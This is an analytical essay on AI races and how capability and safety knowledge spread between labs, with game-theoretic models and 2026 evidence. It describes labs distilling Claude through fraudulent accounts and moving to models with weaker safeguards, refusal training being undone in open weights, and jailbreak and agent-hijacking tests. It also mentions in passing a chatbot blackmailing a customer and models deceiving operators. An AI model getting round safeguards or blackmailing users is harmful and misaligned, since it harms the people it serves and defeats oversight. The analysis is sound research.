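Knowing a rival's position does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Revealing both capabilities lowers the risk if the states are far apart, since they then compete less, but raises it if they are close, since each cuts safety to gain a small edge. The increase in risk outweighs the reduction only when the race is highly decisive.

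Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it rushed to build more than 1,000 by 1965. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, sped up the American space programme by revealing a close rival. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases do not test the model, and each has other explanations. A wish for prestige, for example, could also explain the space race.

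In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They note that leading AI labs have published capability results while still investing in safety, and attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop. That argument weakens as the path to more powerful systems becomes clearer.

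The two models give different results for close, decisive races partly because racers can use the information differently in each. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so each can also match the other's restraint and punish a breakout. Revealing progress is therefore more likely to help when racers can still change course and each believes the other would.

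## When capabilities spread and safety knowledge does not

A lab that publishes its safety work and guards its capability work wants a high safety spillover rate, σ, and a low capability spillover rate, κ. The reverse mix, a low σ with a high κ, can arise even if every lab would rather keep both kinds of knowledge private. Labs earn money by selling access to their models, and rivals can learn from the models' answers. Much of the labs' safety practice stays in-house because it consists of monitors that run on their own servers, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and procedures for deciding when a model is ready. Labs also have their own reasons for withholding some safety work. Stolen weights would produce the same mix, because a thief gets the finished model without the people and systems that supervise it.

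### How far open models trail closed ones

Some developers release their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the models. The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and the strongest closed ones from American companies. The time an open model takes to match a closed one roughly measures how long a capability stays exclusive.

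The research group Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, adds a later estimate for hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also covers hacking and compares 2026 models with those of 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

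| Measured by | Skill | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Many combined | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 17 benchmarks, public and private | 4 to 6 |
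| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 17 benchmarks, public and private | 8 to 10 |

The lag is probably longer than the headline figures, because open models do worse on private tests and leading labs do not always release their best models. Even the longest estimate is under a year. But a short lag does not prove that followers learned from leaders, since followers also do their own research.

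### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is better evidence of spillover, and a developer needs only an account with the rival's service to do it. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

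In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July alone, and said Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to train its Qwen models.

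These counts of competitors' behaviour come from one company, Anthropic, which also uses them to argue for restricting chip exports. They do not measure how much capability the rivals gained. Distillation may copy some skills better than others. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

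A leading lab's safeguards can slow distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable and, when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. How much capability spreads therefore depends partly on the least protected of the leading models.

### Whether the safeguards came too

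Anthropic says that its safeguards "do not transfer" when another lab distils its models. In its own experiments, the company found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. General reasoning carries over to subjects that the distiller never asked about.

A rival could copy some of those limits if it wanted them, by collecting a model's refusals and training on them. DeepSeek apparently used Claude to get the restrictions it needed. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries, probably to steer its own models away from those subjects. A rival cannot copy monitoring, classifiers or user bans this way, because they operate outside the model. AISI adds that these measures require control over access, which a developer gives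 up when it releases weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo much of a model's training to refuse.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's overall capability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, and none of the public agent-hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

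The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a harsher result from the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on malicious wording than on how dangerous the task is. Other Chinese models have done worse. Just Security describes five CAISI reports since January 2025 that found consistently weak safeguards; one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams.

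Weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese labs or to distillation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its most advanced models with open weights without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. It also notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Followers can build safeguards too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Knowledge about safeguards also spreads through publications such as Anthropic's classifier papers. When a model fails to refuse, its developer may still have known how to build much stronger safeguards. The evidence therefore supports a high κ more firmly than a low σ. It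 also concerns misuse, so it reveals little about whether followers could catch a model that deceives its operators.

### Near-frontier systems with old safeguards

If safety knowledge does not spread along with capabilities, a follower can reach a dangerous level of capability before it has learned to handle it. In Gan's calibration, danger is about 2.8 times as high for a follower that matches the leader's capability but lacks one year of the leader's safety research. The leader may have spent that year preparing for this kind of system, but that work does not protect anyone from the follower's version.

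Safeguards on open-weight models also become outdated. A lab that discovers a flaw in a model it hosts can add a new classifier or withdraw the model, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. AISI treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for network defenders to prepare. That time is short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

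Openness can also improve safeguards. An open letter from August 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, argues that open weights let outside researchers find vulnerabilities and develop protections, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This would raise σ as well as κ, at least for safeguards that users choose to install, but it would help less with users who want the model without them.

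### The Saviour's Trap

The lab that holds the safety knowledge may race harder if it believes its rivals lack that knowledge, because it may conclude that everyone is safer if it wins. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds this reasoning into a model of two states racing to deploy AGI.

The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe, and it gains V while the other state, in the simplest version, gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The payoffs are:

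- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state goes first or follows, so the advantage of going first is πV − I, regardless of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Each state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10. Each state wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying first brings an expected gain only if AGI is worth more than 3.75. A planner who counted the harm to both states would wait until it was worth 6.25. If AGI is worth 2, the first state to deploy expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2, so both race to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range by raising its upper limit without changing the lower one.

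If a state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel. The advantage of going first becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium and the resulting behaviour the "Saviour's Trap". The table gives the value of AGI above which a state would go first, if I = 1 and the state estimates its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent.

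| Rival's chance of safe deployment, as the state sees it | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | Below 0 |

If D is 10, a state that thinks it is ten points safer than its rival would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, a difference of five points is enough. So the more a state fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry if it thinks it is safer than its rival.

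Hurrying to beat a careless rival can be justified, because everyone is better off if the safer state wins. But hurrying can also erase the state's safety advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research, by less each year. If four years of research give an 80 percent chance, three years give 70 percent. A state that deploys a year early to forestall a rival at 70 percent therefore loses the whole advantage that justified the rush. Both states may also believe that they are the safer one, and closed safety work makes this more likely because neither can see what the other has done.

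Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each presented being at the frontier as a way to do better than others would. This is Tan's interpretation of their motives, and it does not show that the belief made any of them move faster.

The model also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan accepts that a leader would have no such reason to rush if it could verify that its rival was years from AGI. In another 2025 model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but that model describes states that have not yet started to race. When capability spreads but safety knowledge does not, the rival is close to AGI and looks careless, and both conditions make the trap more likely.

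### Whether this is the worst mix

Despite these dangers, the reverse mix was not the worst of the four in the worked model under any of the assumptions tested. In the main table, which uses m = 2 and b = 0, only opening both kinds of knowledge did better.

The disagreement comes mainly from the assumption that the labs are identical. If they are, leaks reduce the reward for racing without bringing a careless, trailing lab back into contention. Suppose instead that one lab has three units of effort and the other has one, as in the earlier comparison of secrecy and leaks. The winner now avoids disaster with probability S/4, because the labs' shared safety knowledge can add up to four units.

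| Mix | Chance of disaster, m = 2 | Chance of disaster, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 61% | 57% |
| Safety open | 57% | 57% |
| Capability half open | 55% | 61% |
| Safety open, capability half open | 40% | 59% |

The mix of leaked capabilities and closed safety work is the worst only in the very decisive race, and only by two to four points. In that race, the leak gives the smaller lab a real chance of winning with little safety knowledge. Opening safety work as well hardly helps, because the smaller lab stops doing safety research and the larger one cuts back. At m = 2, the calming effect of leaks still outweighs the danger from the smaller lab.

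The table also assumes that knowledge leaks equally in both directions, whereas distillation has mostly transferred it from leaders to followers. A follower whose own discoveries do not leak back keeps more of the reward for racing, so leaks probably weaken its incentive to race by less than in the model.

Setting b to 0 also removes the Saviour's Trap, because a lab that finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster does not care how safe the rival is. In the original model, where each lab has one unit of effort, winning instead of losing is worth (S_A − bS_B)/2 to lab A. Suppose lab A puts 0.6 into safety, nothing spills over and b is 0.5. Winning is worth 0.15 if lab B also puts in 0.6, but 0.25 if it puts in only 0.2. If lab A and this careless rival then share all their safety work, each can use 0.8, and the value of winning falls from 0.25 to 0.20. At b = 0, the same sharing raises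 it from 0.30 to 0.40. Sharing safety work can therefore weaken a lab's incentive to win if the lab mainly fears a careless winner, and strengthen it if the lab mainly fears losing.

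## Research that improves safety and capability at once

The calculations so far assume that safety work only makes systems safer. Much safety research also makes them more capable, and the dual-use share, λ, measures by how much. When λ is above 0, a lab cannot set the two spillover rates independently, because any safety work it publishes also spreads some capability knowledge.

Suppose a lab puts 80 units of effort into capability and 20 into safety. Only a tenth of its capability work reaches rivals (κ = 0.1), and it publishes all its safety work (σ = 1). If λ is 0, rivals can use 8 of the lab's 80 units of capability knowledge. If λ is 0.5, the safety work adds 10 units of capability knowledge, and rivals get all 10. They can then use 18 of 90 units, a fifth instead of a tenth. Even if the lab kept its capability work perfectly secret, rivals would still have 10 of the 90. To get back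 to a tenth without guarding its capability work more tightly, the lab would have to publish only a tenth of its safety work.

### What a rival gains from published safety work

λ differs widely between fields, and there is no standard way to measure it. Learning from human feedback probably has one of the highest values. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that people would rate highly. Researchers developed the method partly to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. It also turned models that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with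 the same method, came out later that year.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give learning from human feedback as their example of a capability externality, a safety advance that also improves performance. A rival that learns the method can benefit commercially by using it to make a model more helpful, without also using it to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

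Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. For example, one model might criticise another's code, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. It aims to stop models from winning approval for work that only looks right. But developers can train a model on anything they can grade, so a reliable way to grade research plans or legal arguments can also be used to make models better at them. A rival that learned the method could train its models on tasks it could not train on before, so λ is likely to be high here too.

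Interpretability research gives a rival less immediate help. Knowing how a model represents deception, for example, does not produce a better model. Occasionally, though, an insight into how models work helps someone build one. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. A Stanford-led group then used tasks modelled on induction heads to test an alternative to the standard design that needs less computation, found what it could not do, and changed it accordingly. Interpretability may therefore have a low λ on average but a high one in a few cases that are hard to predict.

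Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations of dangerous capabilities are unlikely to advance the frontier directly, because they measure a system without changing it. What a rival gains depends on how much the lab shares. A score alone mostly reveals how the lab compares with its rivals. The test itself lets anyone seeking the dangerous capability track their progress. The techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can be the most useful to a rival, because they often work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators use that instruction, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models.

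Monitoring does not change a model's abilities. But a rival that copies a monitor gains a cheaper safeguard and perhaps the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back, which can matter as much in a commercial race as a better model. Bucknall and colleagues include this effect among the ways safety work can advance capabilities. λ for monitoring is therefore low if capability means what a model can do, and higher if it means what a company can sell.

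### Which safety research rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, ask which areas of technical safety rivals such as the United States and China could work on together. They judge each area by four risks:

- The work could advance the most capable systems worldwide.
- It could help a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other national technology.
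- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

Only the first two concern capability knowledge, and λ represents the first better than the second. In the worked model, a published safety method raises both labs' capability equally. A real rival might gain more if it has more chips to use the method on, or if the publisher already knew most of what a lab could learn from the method.

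The table summarises how the four areas fare.

| Area | Effect on capabilities | Other risks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms, which check claims such as how much computing power a training run used | Unlikely if the check only confirms what the parties already know | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security systems, and a partner could plant a backdoor | Less challenging |
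| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents | Minimal, because they codify existing knowledge | States may bend standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computing clusters | Possible, because general-purpose tools also serve capability research | Misuse of shared chips, backdoors and exposure of national systems | More challenging |
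| Evaluations | Possible, through techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Exposure of knowledge about weapons or hacking, and privileged access to models | More challenging |

Individual projects can be more or less risky than the general ranking of their research area. Sharing evaluation software such as the British government's Inspect does not carry the risks of sharing the national infrastructure it runs on. Tests for biased or false content reveal less than tests for hacking skill. Verification also carries risk, since formal methods that prove facts about a system may uncover properties its developers did not know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, so that hidden backdoors are more likely to be found.

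They also describe a Cold War case in which λ was close to 0. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by their own judgement of risk, without measuring it. They do not estimate how much safety each area would add, and they do not advise rivals to avoid the two riskier ones. Verification and protocols rank as less risky largely because neither changes how a model works. That also limits what they can add to safety knowledge, although verification could make it possible to enforce an agreement to slow down. The list omits learning from human feedback, scalable oversight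 and interpretability, where sharing safety knowledge conflicts more sharply with guarding capability knowledge.

### How much dual use a race can tolerate

Adding λ to the worked model shows when publishing dual-use work still helps. Each lab's usable capability becomes

K_i = c_i + κc_j + λS_i.

The new term counts all the safety knowledge a lab can use, including its rival's, because a published method adds capability for any lab that adopts it.

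Suppose both labs devote the same share of effort to safety, and lab A then moves a small amount, ε, from capability to safety. Its usable capability falls by ε but regains λε. Lab B loses κε, as before, and gains λσε from lab A's published safety work. Lab A's capability therefore falls relative to lab B's by

(1 − κ)ε − λ(1 − σ)ε.

In the base model the same move cost lab A (1 − κ)ε. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so as long as the labs put some effort into both kinds of work,

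S/K = (1 + bσ) / [(m/2)(1 − b)(1 − κ − λ(1 − σ))].

Publishing all safety work raises σ from 0 to 1. The top of the fraction rises from 1 to 1 + b, because a lab's safety work now also protects it when its rival wins. The last bracket rises from 1 − κ − λ to 1 − κ, which pushes the other way. Publication therefore raises safety relative to capability only if

(1 + b)/(1 − κ) > 1/(1 − κ − λ),

which rearranges to

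λ < b(1 − κ)/(1 + b).

The threshold doesn't depend on decisiveness, m, and it is the same for any partial increase in σ. If b is 0.5, λ must be below one third when no capability knowledge leaks and below one sixth when half of it leaks. The threshold is 0 when b is 0, so between bitter rivals any dual use makes publication lower S/K. Even as b approaches 1, the threshold without leaks only approaches one half.

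The table uses b = 0.5 and m = 3. At m = 2, the labs would already put all their effort into safety by the time λ reached the threshold.

| κ | Threshold for λ | λ | S/K, safety work private | S/K, safety work published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 4.44 | 4.00 |

Safety work with a dual-use share (λ) of 0.2 can be worth publishing when capabilities stay secret (κ = 0) but not when half of them leak. Moving effort into safety reduces a lab's lead, but if the work is private and dual-use, the lab keeps the extra capability, which offsets part of the loss. With full secrecy, each unit of effort moved into safety reduces the lead by 0.8 units. If the lab publishes, its rival gains the same extra capability and the loss rises to 1 unit, an increase of 25 percent. The benefit of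 the safety work rises by 50 percent, from 1 to 1 + b with b = 0.5, so publishing is better.

At κ = 0.5, capability work produces a smaller lead. Moving a unit of work into safety reduces the lead by 0.3 units if the work is private and 0.5 if it is public. This 67 percent increase in lost lead outweighs the 50 percent gain in benefit. Guarding capabilities therefore makes dual-use publication easier to tolerate, because the lost bonus is then small compared with the lead each lab gives up anyway by moving work into safety.

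This is not a reason to guard capabilities, because S/K is about twice as high in the leaky rows as in the secret ones, whether or not the labs publish. A lab can use the threshold to judge whether publication helps at a given κ, but a planner who could choose κ would need to weigh much more.

A lower S/K does not always mean more danger. Publication raises usable safety knowledge, S, by at least 75 percent in all four rows. If the chance of disaster depends on S alone, as in the original version of the model, publication lowers that chance even above the threshold. The threshold matters when more capable systems need more safety knowledge to control, because a method that makes every lab's model much more powerful may then create more danger than it removes.

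### When safety work speeds up the lab that does it

A capability gain from safety work can also help make more safety work possible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another of Gan's papers, considers one lab and a regulator that divides the lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, but it cannot delay any capability by more than 12 months or take more than a set amount of service from customers. In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the service they would receive during the most dangerous stretch of development.

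The paper's main question is whether computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will release when it ends. In the baseline, the extra computing power should come from customers alone if they could use more than about 63.5 percent of all computing power when research ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. If safety's share rises from 5 to about 15 percent, with the increase taken from customers, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using most of the safety computing power early lowers the risk to 51 percent.

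Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities. In three of them, a unit of safety computing advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability computing, a spillover that corresponds to λ = 0.2 in the worked model. In the ten without this spillover, the best fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with constant shares. With the spillover, the rule can fall short by 5.9 points at the baseline budget if customers can use all the chips that research releases.

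The shortfall comes from computing power that the fixed rule could have taken for safety but did not, rather than from extra danger. In the run that adds only the 0.2 spillover, the fixed rule gives a 58.7 percent risk of catastrophe, against 58.0 percent without the spillover. Capability research goes about 2 percent faster, which by the paper's formulas brings the end of the dangerous period forward by less than a week. An informed regulator would know that customers were getting better models sooner and losing less service than expected, so it could take more computing power for safety without exceeding the limit and bring the risk down to 53.2 percent. The worst shortfall would disappear if the regulator learned whether safety work speeds capability, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

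That result depends on a regulator who turns the gain into safety. The model represents a rival only as a deadline. A lab in a race could keep the extra speed as lead time, and if it published the work, its rivals would speed up as well. The value of 0.2 is also an assumption. To measure it, an auditor would first have to tell safety research from capability research, and the records are poor. According to Gan, Anthropic used best-effort labels for a single week in 2026 to estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety.

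### Safety research that needs capable models

Safety research can also depend on capability research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against states racing but set out the arguments for it, including the claim that progress in alignment depends on progress in capability. Two points support this claim. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings about weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. Capable systems can also do alignment research, and OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for that purpose. If both points are right, slowing capability research also slows safety research, so caution improves safety less than it seems to.

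Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing would make safety research less likely to be effective and would add other catastrophic risks, such as preventive war. Capable models also produce safety research only if someone chooses to spend resources on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the promised 20 percent of computing power.

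Gan's runs give a rough idea of how much this dependence matters. In one run, the productivity of a month of safety work triples as capability advances, while the total knowledge gained by the end of a full-speed race stays the same, so more of it arrives after some of the danger has passed. This raises the risk at full speed from 75 to 78 percent. A rule that gives safety 14.5 percent of computing power lowers the risk to 62 percent, compared with 58 percent without the dependence. Even so, Gan finds that safety computing should fall over time relative to customers' computing, so that safety work comes early. Under the baseline assumptions, this could reverse only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive.

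Some safety research depends on access to capable models, so a lab that guards its capabilities may also hold back safety work by others. Outside researchers who can study only older models may solve problems that no longer matter and miss current ones. A lab can reduce this conflict by letting them study a finished model without revealing how it was trained. They can then test it for deception or attack its safeguards. They could still train another model on its outputs (distillation), but a lab can vet a few researchers more easily than all its customers.

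### Evidence that Anthropic withheld from its rivals

A fact that helps people judge danger can also help them build stronger systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a lab that speeds up sharply has less time to prepare for each new system. Anthropic gave METR internal data and kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

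METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

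A finding that a lab is moving twice as fast as before is mostly information about its competitive position, but the evidence for it may include know-how, such as which research tasks AI does well and how the lab organises that work. Anthropic's explanation implies that much of the evidence was know-how, though outsiders cannot check this.

Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions on the same grounds in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British House of Commons committee. White declined to supply the unredacted report, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which include an estimate, with substantial uncertainty,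 that most of the acceleration comes from using AI to do research.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that even if commercial secrets should not be published, they can still be disclosed to Parliament in confidence, and he asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. A committee does not build AI systems, so it could scrutinise the evidence with little risk of speeding up a competitor, provided that nobody leaked it. But rival labs would not see the evidence, including anything in it that might help them judge how fast their own research was accelerating.

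## Whether rivals share safety knowledge by choice

For most of its safety research, a lab decides whether to publish, so the safety spillover rate, σ, depends heavily on what labs gain or lose by publishing. In the worked model, a lab that considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster has no reason to publish any safety research, but real labs publish a good deal of it. Philosophers of science have studied the similar question of why scientists who compete to be first share findings that help their competitors.

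In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "communist norm" in science, under which researchers share their findings with the whole community. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites surveys in which more than 90 percent of scientists recognised this norm. The norm is in tension with the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Scientists working on the same problem therefore compete for a single prize, much like AI labs.

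### A contract to share

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that competing research groups would all be willing to sign a contract to share what they know. In the model, each group has some chance of eventually making the discovery. If two groups would both make it, each has some chance of making it first, which Strevens calls its race-clinching probability. Sharing doesn't change the race-clinching probabilities if it raises both groups' chances of success, brings both discoveries forward by the same amount of time, or speeds both groups up by the same factor.

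Suppose group F has a 50 percent chance of ever making a discovery and group G has a 40 percent chance. Their successes are independent, and when both would succeed, F comes first 60 percent of the time. If sharing helps them equally, their chances rise to 75 and 60 percent, and F still comes first in 60 percent of the cases where both would succeed. If sharing helps G more, F's chance rises to 60 percent and G's to 70 percent, and F comes first in only half of those cases.

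| | F wins | G wins | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Sharing helps both equally | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Sharing helps G more | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Both groups would sign in the second case. In the third case, F would refuse because its chance of winning would fall from 42 to 39 percent.

If labs in an AI race shared capability knowledge, a follower would learn more than the leader, so the leader would refuse. Most safety findings, except dual-use ones, don't bring any lab closer to a more powerful system. Sharing them makes every lab's system safer and should barely change each lab's chance of winning. Labs with any concern about disaster could therefore agree to share safety work while keeping their capability work secret.

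Sharing even a pure safety finding can affect the race, because the lab that receives it saves effort. If lab A does 20 units of safety research and lab B does 5, an exchange saves lab B up to 20 units and lab A at most 5. Lab B can spend the difference on capability and catch up. The lab that does the most safety research then has the least reason to agree to an exchange.

Compliance is also a problem. As Heesen describes it, Strevens's groups face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they all do better if everyone shares but each does better still by keeping its own work secret. Strevens favours a rule of sharing everything partly because more selective rules are harder to run. A safety-only contract would have this difficulty, because a lab could withhold a finding by calling it capability research, and its rivals would have trouble checking.

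### Publishing for credit

Heesen argues that scientists often need no contract to share their results, because publishing is in their own interest. In his model, scientists race through a project in steps, each worth some credit. Whoever finishes a step can publish it and collect the credit, or keep it secret and start on the next step before anyone else.

Suppose two equally fast scientists face two equally hard steps worth 50 points each, and one of them has just finished the first step. If she publishes, she gets 50 points and an even chance of the other 50, for an average of 75. If she keeps the result secret, she has an even chance of finishing the second step before her rival finishes the first, and then she gets all 100. Otherwise her rival catches up and publishes the first step, leaving her only an even chance of the last 50. Secrecy averages 62.5 points, so she should publish.

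If the first step is worth 10 points and the second 90, publishing earns an average of 55 points and secrecy earns 72.5. When the steps are equally hard, secrecy is better whenever the second step is worth more than twice as much as the first.

Heesen proves a general version for any number of scientists and steps. If credit is proportional to difficulty, or favours the earlier steps, the only equilibrium is for everyone to publish each step as soon as they complete it. Heesen accepts that this condition can fail when whoever puts the steps together gets an outsized share of the credit. Schawlow and Townes, for example, published the theory behind the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

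Capability research in AI probably fails Heesen's condition, since most of the money comes from finished systems. Safety research fits it better, because a lab that publishes safety work gives up little of its lead and gains a reputation that may help it recruit staff and deal with regulators. Heesen and Strevens disagree about why scientists share, but both models suggest labs would be more willing to publish safety work than capability work.

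Heesen's argument covers only results big enough to publish. Scientists share much less of their raw data and detailed methods, and much practical safety knowledge, such as incident logs and monitor settings, is of this kind. Heesen proposes giving credit for these smaller contributions too. Companies may also care less about scientific credit. In *To be scientific is to be communist* (2023), Bright and Heesen tentatively treat the sharing norm as the mark of science, separating it from commercial research.

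### Who gets the blame when a system fails

Companies have a commercial reason to share safety knowledge more readily than capability knowledge. If one company's chatbot cannot solve a customer's problem, a competitor can win the customer by showing that its own chatbot can. If a chatbot blackmails a customer, competitors cannot easily show that theirs are safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. Customers can also try another product after a wrong answer, but they could not recover from a disaster that killed everyone.

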